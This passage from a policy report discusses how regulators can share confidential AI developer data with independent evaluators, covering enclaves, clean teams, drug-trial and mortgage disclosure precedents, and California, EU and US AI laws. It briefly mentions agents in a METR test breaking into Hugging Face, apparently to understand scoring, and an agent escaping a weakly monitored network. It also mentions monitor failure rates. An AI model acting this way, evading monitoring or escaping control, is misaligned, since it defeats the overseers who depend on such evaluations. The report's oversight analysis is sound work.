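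- Safe project: is this a legitimate use of the reports, with a likely public benefit?
- Safe people: do the evaluators have the right skills, and can the regulator trust them to follow the rules?
- Safe setting: can they copy the reports, or only read them in a secure environment?
- Safe data: has the regulator removed details they don't need, such as customers' names?
- Safe outputs: could anything they publish reveal a secret?

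A strong safeguard can make up for a weaker one. For example, the regulator can leave more detail in the reports if evaluators can only read them in a locked room. This helps because removing detail can ruin an evaluation, as Zaccour and colleagues found.

The last question usually leads to an output check. Researchers work freely inside the secure environment, but a staff member examines each table or chart before it leaves. A typical rule blocks any figure based on fewer than ten people, because readers might identify one of them. Checkers can apply such rules quickly and consistently.

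Evaluators of frontier AI write a lot of prose, which is harder to check for confidential information. A sentence such as "the agent escaped because the company monitored only outgoing web traffic" is both an important finding and a hint to attackers. The regulator should do the checking, using a published list of reasons for refusal and a short deadline, because if the developer did it, the developer would regain much of the control over publication that a sharing law should take away. The developer could still comment on security risks, and the regulator could ask the evaluator to reword a sentence before blocking it.

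Some information may be too sensitive even for most of the evaluator's staff to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing it on site to part of the team under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or using AI to summarise or analyse it for the evaluators. Letting part of the team read it is safer for the quality of the evaluation, because a summary can leave out a crucial detail.

### Clean teams and penalties

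Article 8 of the Commission's new regulation provides for a clean team, a small group of outsiders who can read one company's secrets but can't pass them to the company that hired them. Suppose the Commission accuses OpenAI of breaking the AI Act, and the Commission's file includes documents from Anthropic. A limited number of OpenAI's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read those documents in full. They would have to give the Commission their names in advance, use the documents only for the case and related proceedings, and show them to nobody outside the team. The Commission could also require them to read some documents at its premises.

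The experts can't be OpenAI employees when they join the team. They can go to work for OpenAI or a competitor later, but if they do so during the investigation or the following three years, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents. The US Treasury's one-year ban for staff with access to confidential transaction data is stricter but shorter. A long ban could be a serious problem for evaluators of frontier AI, since frontier developers employ so many of the people with the relevant skills.

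The EU thus accepts that outside experts working for one developer can read another developer's secrets under the right conditions, so it would be hard to argue that an independent evaluator couldn't safely do so under the same conditions. A developer could object that the clean team exists because an accused company has a right to defend itself, which evaluators lack. That is a good argument against giving evaluators a legal right of access, but it doesn't show that access would be unsafe.

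All these arrangements rely on penalties. TSCA's criminal offence doesn't cover honest mistakes. A contract can cover carelessness too, but a small non-profit could never pay for the loss of a frontier developer's most valuable secrets. The threat of losing access probably matters more to most evaluators, because they need access to do their work.

### Testing a model that nobody hands over

People can use some secret information without seeing it. An evaluator might have test questions that a developer must not see, because the developer could train its model on them. *Double Blind Evals*, the report of a 2026 pilot, cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access has considered the developer's security but not the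 evaluator's. The developer usually will not hand over its model's weights.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a protected area of a computer, with a chip that encrypts everything in the area's memory so that even the owner of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

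1. The developer or the evaluator rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud provider. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special privileges.
2. The chip produces a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, a code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it.
3. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. Most of the software is open source, so either side can rebuild it and calculate the fingerprint independently.
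4. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its tests, both over encrypted connections. Code runs only if both sides approve it.
5. The enclave runs the tests, sends the overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

Either side can hide parts of its code from the other if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Google DeepMind announced the pilot in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was small and far from Google's most capable at the time. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions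 about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

This was a clear advance on a 2024 test described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The non-profit ran that test with staff from Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public dataset, so no secrets were at risk. In 2026, the participants trusted the system with real secrets, and Google's lawyers and security staff agreed to it. Their agreement may be the most useful result, because a developer that refuses such a test will find it harder to claim that no safe method exists.

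Other organisations are working on similar methods. Trask and colleagues report that MLCommons has evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in an enclave. Microsoft and Anthropic have also worked on running language models in enclaves to protect users' data, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, has a research agreement with OpenMined to run secure evaluations and use the results to develop voluntary standards.

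### What an enclave can't do

The pilot's security depended on trusting the chip manufacturers and the cloud provider not to work together. Google was both the model's developer and the cloud provider. The pilot still has value because enclaves are designed to protect users from their cloud provider. But an evaluator with government secrets would do better to choose a provider that doesn't own the model.

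Trask and colleagues seem too confident when they write that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the computer's memory. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. Some of these keys sign the software's fingerprint, so an attacker could use them to pass off a fake enclave as a real one. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a cloud provider has, and Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against attacks of this kind.

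Even a perfect enclave wouldn't by itself prove that the developer uploaded the right model. The developer could upload a safer version than the one its customers use, and an evaluator who can't see the weights might not notice. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to file a fingerprint of each model's weights, which the enclave could compare with the uploaded model. Someone would still need to verify that customers get the same model.

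Enclaves also work best for tests that the evaluator can write in advance. METR's investigators at OpenAI would have learned very little from overall scores. Evaluators can also use an enclave to analyse confidential documents, but this won't show whether the company wrote them honestly or left some out.

Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proofs among the established privacy technologies that OpenMined's infrastructure draws on. A developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and produces an answer with a proof. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that the answer came from the committed weights.

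The main problem is how much computation the proofs need. zkLLM, a 2024 paper, reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to 1,000 questions one after another would take more than ten days, and frontier models are much larger. zkGPT, a 2025 paper, reported proofs in under 25 seconds, but for the much smaller GPT-2. The developer also needs to know the question to produce the proof, so this method hides the model but not the test. Secure multi-party computation can hide both by splitting the calculation between the two sides, but it is usually even slower for large models.

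*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that could confirm that a test ran on the right model and reveal only the result. The chips could also show a regulator that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. This is still a proposal, and replacing the chips developers already use would take years.

### When confidential files leak

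Nobody seems to keep a complete record of leaks from arrangements like these, but a few well-known cases show how they happen. In the patent dispute between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers were allowed to read Apple's confidential licensing agreements, but its employees were not. In 2012, the lawyers sent Samsung an expert's report without fully redacting the terms of Apple's licence with Nokia, and the report reached many employees. The court later ordered the law firm to pay about $2 million in costs. The leak was apparently an accident, as one would expect when people redact long documents in a hurry. A clean team for AI should have someone outside the team check its redactions.

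Regulators have also lost confidential data to hackers. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online the following month, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

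Neither of those leaks involved an outside evaluator. A regulator with filings from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies and criminals, whether or not it shared anything. Its best protection is not to collect what it doesn't need, especially model weights, which can stay with the developer or pass briefly through an enclave. If evaluators read the remaining documents in the regulator's own secure environment, sharing creates no extra copies.

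## Publishing company data and evaluators' findings

Company information that a regulator publishes can reach people no official would have thought to invite. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the information or that the company will behave better. Data on drug trials and mortgage lending have been published for long enough to show what publication can and can't do.

### The missing Tamiflu trials

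In 2009, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi questioned the evidence for Tamiflu, Roche's brand of the flu drug oseltamivir. Governments were stockpiling it for a pandemic (the UK eventually spent about £424 million on it), hoping it would prevent complications such as pneumonia. A 2006 review by Cochrane, a network of researchers who pool evidence on medical treatments, had concluded that it did. Hayashi pointed out that this conclusion depended on a 2003 analysis of ten industry-sponsored trials.

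According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, only two of the ten trials had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. When the Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data, it first declined and then provided only some files. The reviewers warned that their earlier finding on complications "may be unreliable" and kept asking for the clinical study reports, which drug companies write for regulators. These reports can run to thousands of pages for a trial that fills ten in a journal. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, released some of its copies in 2011. Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes the similar drug Relenza, provided full reports in 2013.

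Jefferson, Jones and colleagues obtained 107 reports from EMA and the two companies for *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), which analysed 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug cut the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3, but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. For every 22 adults who took it as treatment, one extra person vomited.

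The pneumonia result shows why the reviewers wanted the full reports. Treatment seemed to prevent about one case per 100 patients, but nobody had verified these diagnoses. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not statistically significant. None of the treatment trials reported pneumonia confirmed by X-ray.

The argument continued despite the new evidence. In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues published a more favourable analysis in The Lancet, using individual patients' data from nine Roche trials. A foundation that Roche supported paid for the work.

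| Analysis of Tamiflu as a treatment | Patients counted | Complications | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 analysis of ten trials | Those with confirmed flu | 55% fewer chest complications treated with antibiotics | 59% fewer |
| Jefferson and colleagues | All adults in the trials | No significant effect on serious complications | No significant effect |
| Dobson and colleagues | Adults with confirmed flu | 44% fewer chest complications treated with antibiotics | 63% fewer |

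Much of the disagreement is about whether to count trial participants who didn't have flu. A flu drug can't be expected to help people with some other infection, so including them makes the drug look weaker. But the trials identified flu partly by a fourfold rise in antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues found this rise less often in people who took Tamiflu. If the drug affects who is classed as infected, excluding everyone else makes the comparison unfair. Counting all participants also fits a pandemic better, because doctors would give the drug to many people before testing them.

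Doctors also kept using Tamiflu. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Penttinen and Catchpole, 2016) reported that European countries still generally recommended such drugs for hospital patients with severe or worsening flu. In 2017, the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu to a lower tier of its list of essential medicines. Access to the reports shifted the dispute from hidden trials to methods, which other researchers can examine, but it didn't produce agreement.

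### Europe's publication policy

The Cochrane reviewers spent years asking for documents that regulators already held. EMA's Policy 0070 was meant to make such requests unnecessary. The policy took effect on 1 January 2015, according to Ropes & Gray's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data* (2023), and EMA began publishing clinical data in October 2016.

EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists the documents EMA publishes: an overview and a summary of the clinical evidence, and the study reports with their protocols and statistical methods. EMA publishes them even if it rejects the drug or the company withdraws its application. Anyone with a free account can read or download them. They don't include datasets of individual patients' results, so a reader could check how a trial defined pneumonia but couldn't repeat Dobson's analysis.

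The company proposes redactions and must justify those made for commercial reasons. EMA reviews them and generally doesn't consider clinical data commercially confidential. Redactions that protect people's privacy appear as blue boxes and commercial ones as black boxes, each with a label, so readers know why a passage is missing. EMA also publishes the company's account of how it anonymised the report and how much this reduced the report's usefulness.

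In its first year, EMA published files on 50 medicines. It then suspended the policy in December 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid products, and for these alone it published 206,771 pages in 2022, with 57,428 downloads by users, according to its webinar slides (EMA, 2023). The downloads suggest demand for the files, but don't show how many people reanalysed the data.

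EMA restarted the policy in September 2023 for drugs with new active substances, and planned to expand it from April 2025. It must now publish the clinical data within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on a drug, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*. At the time of the restart, EMA had no plan to request files for drugs authorised during the suspension. For most of those drugs, researchers still have to ask for documents one at a time.

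The gap of nearly five years shows the weakness of relying on an agency's own policy, which the agency can suspend when short of staff. A statute would be harder to suspend, though the agency would still need money to carry it out. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation now provides a legal basis for publishing trial results, but it mainly covers trials conducted in the EU. EMA's policy covers studies from anywhere that a company used to support its application.

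### The PTC and MSD rulings

EU citizens and residents can also request EMA's documents under the EU's general access law. EMA must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Two companies used the commercial interests exception to argue that their entire reports should be presumed confidential.

Another drug company had requested a study report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and PTC wanted to keep the report confidential. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. In both cases, EMA had agreed to redact some details but not to withhold the documents entirely. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, recommended that the Court side with the companies.

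The Court ruled for EMA in both cases on 22 January 2020. It held that an agency may presume that a whole class of documents is confidential, but doesn't have to. If the agency examines a document individually, a company that objects must identify the passages it wants to protect and explain how releasing them would harm it. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. xAI's trade secret claims in California had a similar problem because they were too general.

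Companies have a serious worry that a rival might use a published full report to seek approval in a country with weaker rules than the EU's. EU law stops makers of generic drugs from relying on another company's trial data for eight years after approval. Under the rulings, a company can still raise this risk if it can show how a particular passage would help the rival.

### Canada's change of status

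Under Vanessa's Law, which Canada's Parliament passed in 2014, the health minister may disclose confidential business information to a person who works to protect or promote health, if the disclosure is for a related purpose.

Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, tested this power in early 2016 by asking Health Canada, the national drug regulator, for data on Tamiflu, Relenza and three human papillomavirus vaccines. Health Canada eventually agreed that he met both conditions but insisted on a confidentiality agreement, according to The BMJ's *Precedent pushing practice* (2018), written by people who brought the case. When he refused to sign, Health Canada denied his requests.

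In July 2018, the Federal Court found Health Canada's refusal unreasonable. Parliament had wanted more outside scrutiny of drugs, and a researcher bound by confidentiality couldn't have shown readers the data behind his conclusions. Smart & Biggar's *First judicial consideration of Vanessa's Law* reports that the court ordered Health Canada to release all sections of the study reports and the electronic datasets, including data on individual participants. Doshi therefore got more data than EMA publishes, but the process took over two years and he relied on a law firm that worked for free.

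Later researchers don't need to sue as Doshi did. Under regulations Canada adopted in March 2019, most clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made a final decision on the drug. The two main exceptions are information the company didn't use to support the application and descriptions of test methods that only the company uses. Health Canada was planning the change before Doshi won. Bereskin & Parr's *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher* mentions draft guidance from April 2018, under which manufacturers would remove personal information before release.

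Under the 2014 law, the information stays confidential and an official decides who can see it and on what terms, whereas the 2019 regulations remove its confidential status, so Health Canada no longer needs an agreement to protect it. Companies also know the rule before they apply, which in the United States would help the government defend against a claim like Monsanto's.

### Mortgage data and the missing variables

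Published data can raise questions that they are not detailed enough to answer, as happened with mortgage lending. Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975 because community groups suspected that banks refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods. At first, lenders reported only where they made loans. Amendments in 1989 required them to report every application, including the applicant's race, sex and income, and the lender's decision.

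The first such figures, for 1990, showed that lenders turned down Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white ones. Lenders replied, correctly, that the figures left out credit histories, debts and other legitimate reasons for refusal. These omissions made any conclusion about the role of race "impossible", according to Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*.

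The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked 131 local lenders for 38 more facts about each applicant. An early version of the study, by Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, describes the method. They sought data on all the Black and Hispanic applicants at these lenders and on 3,300 white applicants chosen at random. After removing incomplete and unsuitable records, they had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from Black and Hispanic applicants. They modelled the probability of denial, *P(D)*, like this:

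*P(D) = f(F, R, L, T, C)*

Here *F* is the applicant's ability to make the loan payments, *R* is the risk of default, *L* is what the lender could lose, *T* is the terms of the loan, and *C* is the applicant's personal characteristics, including race. If race played no part in lenders' decisions, adding it to a model that already included every legitimate factor should have made no difference.

The lenders were right that other factors explained much of the original 18-point gap in rejection rates between minority and white applicants, but just over 8 percentage points remained, according to the Boston Fed (2020). Lenders rejected 28% of minority applicants, and the model predicted that they would have rejected only 20% of white applicants with the same characteristics. The 1992 version instead estimated that lenders would reject 17% of minority applicants who had white applicants' characteristics,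 compared with 11% of white applicants.

Examiners who visited one bank at a time would probably have missed this, because more than 80% of applicants had some flaw that could justify a refusal and most lenders had few minority applicants. The pattern appeared only when Munnell and colleagues combined many lenders' records. Collecting the records took about an hour and cost about $30 per application, according to the few lenders who kept track.

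Critics raised several objections to the study, and Browne and Tootell, two of its authors, replied in 1995. A popular objection was that if lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard, minority borrowers should default less often than white borrowers, but foreclosure rates in white and minority neighbourhoods were similar. Browne and Tootell replied that averages can hide a stricter standard. For example, lenders might accept white applicants with up to a 5% risk of default but minority applicants only up to 4%. If most white applicants have a 1% risk and most minority applicants have a 3% risk, minority borrowers will still default more often on average. The foreclosure figures were also for neighbourhoods rather than individual borrowers, and over half the minority applicants planned to buy in mostly white areas.

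Other critics claimed that the model left out important variables or that the data contained errors. Browne and Tootell answered that most of the supposedly missing variables were in the study's appendix, and that the real errors didn't affect the result. Researchers could check this themselves, because in 1993 the bank had given them the dataset without lenders' identities, census tracts and details of applicants' occupations. The main regressions gave virtually identical results without that information.

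In 1998, Theodore Day and Stan Liebowitz reported that the effect of race largely disappeared when they removed suspect records and added lenders' judgements of whether applicants met the lenders' guidelines. Stephen Ross and John Yinger later reanalysed the data and defended the main finding, partly because those judgements could be biased. Their defence seems convincing on this point, though a model of past decisions cannot completely rule out a missing factor.

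The public data are more detailed now, but they still have a similar gap. Since 2018, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's policy has been to publish loan-level records that identify the lender. To protect borrowers' privacy, it replaces loan amounts and property values with the midpoint of a $10,000 range, groups ages, and leaves out credit scores and addresses. Officials can take credit scores into account because lenders must report them to the government. An outsider who finds a racial disparity in the public file will face much the same objection that lenders made in 1991. A legislature could keep the privacy protections for the public file and let approved evaluators use the full file in a secure environment.

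### Does publication improve conduct?

The Boston study seems to have influenced lenders. Browne and Tootell wrote that many lenders had re-examined their practices and that supervisors had changed how they looked for discrimination. But they were judging the influence of their own work, and they did not measure whether it had narrowed the racial gap.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about disclosure in general. Their paper, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describes three fallacies in laws that make AI developers publish information about training data.

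One problem is the specification gap, where a law requires disclosures that don't serve the law's purpose. A songwriter may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her lyrics. California's AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include copyrighted material, but she couldn't learn from a yes whether her lyrics were included. She would need to check whether a particular text was in the training data, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to allow this. The original mortgage data had the same defect, because they showed who was refused a loan but not whether the refusal was justified.

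The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes companies publish or checks what they publish. US food labels are a discouraging precedent. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels this way, and it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the state law that would probably apply sets penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A developer might reasonably risk those penalties rather than publish details that would help copyright owners sue. By contrast, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

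Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Consumers may not understand it, or every competing product may have the same problem. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies had little to fear from over-reporting. Google responded to AB 2013 with one brief statement covering products from advertising to YouTube, in which it acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave more detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the published summaries is specific enough to change how developers use data.

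These examples show that disclosure can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. In a 2019 pooled analysis of food labelling studies, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling was associated with about 64% less artificial trans fat in products, though few studies measured this. Manufacturers could replace trans fat, and a laboratory can test for it. Training data is harder to replace, since every developer may want the same copyrighted books, and harder to check, since outsiders can rarely tell from a model what went into it.

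Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else. The Tamiflu and Boston cases support this advice, because in both, specialists spent months or years on material that few patients or borrowers would ever read. The specialists also needed more information than the companies had originally published.

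### Raw data, redacted reports and bare conclusions

How much an outsider can check depends on what the regulator or evaluator publishes. The table uses Tamiflu as an example.

| What the reader gets | What the reader can check | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion: "Tamiflu reduces complications" | Whether it agrees with other public evidence | The methods, the results, and that no trials are missing |
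| Redacted report | How the trial diagnosed pneumonia, whether the company followed its plan, and whether the conclusion follows from the results | The totals, and that the redactions hide nothing important |
| Raw data on each patient | Whether the totals are right, and whether counting only people with flu changes the answer | That the company recorded the data honestly and left nobody out |

Raw data allow the most checks but don't replace a report. A column headed "pneumonia" doesn't show whether patients reported it themselves, so a reader also needs the protocol and definitions.

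The same choices apply to an evaluator's findings about AI. METR published its account of the Hugging Face break-in as a redacted report. Readers can follow METR's reasoning and judge the thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, but they can't read the transcripts and classify the agents' motives themselves. If METR had published only a conclusion, such as "the agents wanted to understand the test's scoring", readers wouldn't have had even the extracts to judge. Contracts can prevent an evaluator from publishing more, whereas Medicare lets a hospital check an evaluator's figures but not block the report.

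If the full transcripts were published, attackers might learn from them how the agents broke in. A regulator that held the transcripts could instead publish a redacted report and give the full transcripts to a second evaluator, which would repeat the analysis and publish whether it reached the same conclusions. This would give the public a check on the first evaluator without revealing the dangerous details. Both evaluators would still depend on the developer's records, so the second should also look for missing transcripts, as METR's team did.

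## What frontier AI laws and bills let regulators share

A regulator can pass one evaluator's transcripts to another only if it has the transcripts and the law lets it share them. Frontier AI laws rarely meet either condition. Under most of them, companies and sometimes evaluators report to government, but government almost never passes company information on to evaluators. The European Union is the main exception, though its regulator can refuse to share.

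### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the Office, usually every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Certain employees can report dangers to the state's Attorney General.

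The Office and the Attorney General "may transmit" incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They aren't required to share the reports, and evaluators aren't among the listed recipients.

SB 53's rule for the internal-use summaries is stricter. The Office must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know", and the law gives it no express power to send the summaries to anyone else. Evaluators might want these summaries most, because models that the public can't use are the hardest to study from outside.

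All three kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on incidents, but it must combine the information, leave out developers' names and protect their trade secrets.

Even a strong duty to share would produce little under SB 53, because developers have to file so little. An incident report must contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. By comparison, METR's investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts to understand the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it must keep the original for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to show the original to the state.

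California may also stop receiving some incident reports. The Office can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then satisfies SB 53's incident-reporting duty, even if the federal rule doesn't require it to report to California. This would spare developers some duplicate paperwork but leave the state with fewer reports to share.

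SB 53 doesn't give evaluators access to developers either. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each time it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could presumably comply by saying so.

The law's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It bars developers from retaliating against employees with certain safety responsibilities who report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or particular colleagues. An employee who reported such a danger to an embedded evaluator couldn't rely on this protection, though other laws might apply.

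### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Office receives much more detailed documents. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

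Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, for each new model, a report that describes the model's risks and safeguards and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm, with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories have to publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

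The AI Office has no general duty to give these documents to evaluators, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect any trade secrets in them. The main exceptions are members of the scientific panel, who can read a developer's documents for a particular task if the AI Office agrees, and experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model under Article 92. Anyone in the EU can also request documents under the general access law, but its exception for commercial interests would probably cover much of what developers file.

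The Code is more generous with direct access. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. After release, they should also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model
- its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers
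- the version with the fewest safeguards.

Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow basic rules, such as not misusing people's data. A developer generally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. This is a clear improvement on the agreement for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's approval for the public post.

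However, the developer is the first to judge how many evaluators are "adequate". Access after release also covers only models on the market, not those a developer uses only internally.

### Laws that apply later

CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers or systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can apply and what they must prove. The agency must consider the organisations' technical expertise, their independence from the companies they assess, and how they manage conflicts of interest.

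Each designated organisation must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its standards and methods, and on any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. The organisation can redact trade secrets and security information. It doesn't have to report what it found at any developer, so California will learn little about AI itself from these reports.

SB 813 gives the organisations no right of access and doesn't require developers to hire one, but it gives developers a small incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore use a favourable audit in its defence, though an unfavourable one might help the person suing. The final version passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026),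 perhaps because it demands little of anyone but the agency and the evaluators.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says an auditor must give its report to the company it audits, but doesn't mention a copy for the state. It also describes independence rules, including a ban on negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. Auditors also can't stop their employees from reporting wrongdoing in certain ways, which could matter if an auditor ignored a serious problem to keep a client.

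Neither law provides for sharing company data, but together they could make sharing easier later. Medicare had to decide who counted as a qualified evaluator before it could send anyone claims data. California will already have criteria and a list of evaluators if it decides to share developers' filings.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, applies from 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports. The department is used to supervising banks and insurers in confidence, so it probably won't offer its files to evaluators without being asked.

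### What the FRONTIER Act would give the government

The most ambitious American bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive developers' reports and license independent verification organisations. As introduced, it has three tiers of duties, and each developer would also have to meet the duties of the tiers below its own.

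| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance; report on risks from internal use |
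| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are good enough |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than that of SB 53, California's law. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the bill counts it even without such harm. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify.

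It also lets developers remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from the safety documents they publish, but they must send the Under Secretary unredacted copies. The drafting is less clear for the annual audits. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to a redacted version of the audit report on request, while the general rule gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. Together, these provisions seem to give the Under Secretary the full report and the Attorney General only the redacted one.

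The rules for verification organisations are simpler. At least every six months, the organisation sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to the finished report before the government sees it. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also see the supporting materials on request. If the organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

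### What the public would see

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of a verification report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact only as much as is "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, privacy or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", and it must describe and justify what it removed.

The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worrying because the report is meant to assess a developer's safeguards, so nearly everything interesting in it will concern such a mechanism. A developer could use this ground to remove a finding that its monitoring system misses half of all attacks. It would have a good reason to hide how attackers get past the system, but a much weaker reason to hide the failure rate.

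The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can request a review of a redaction they consider too broad, and the Under Secretary must complete the review within 30 days. The organisation that wrote the report can't request one, even though it knows best what the redaction hides. The bill doesn't expressly require a developer that loses the review to restore the text, but most probably would, because violating the publication rules can bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

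Material that the Under Secretary receives under the verification rules would be exempt from public-records requests. The exemption wouldn't cover incident reports or the unredacted safety documents, because developers file those under a different section. Exemption 4, the existing exemption for confidential business information, would probably protect most of those documents and reports anyway.

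### What evaluators would get from developers

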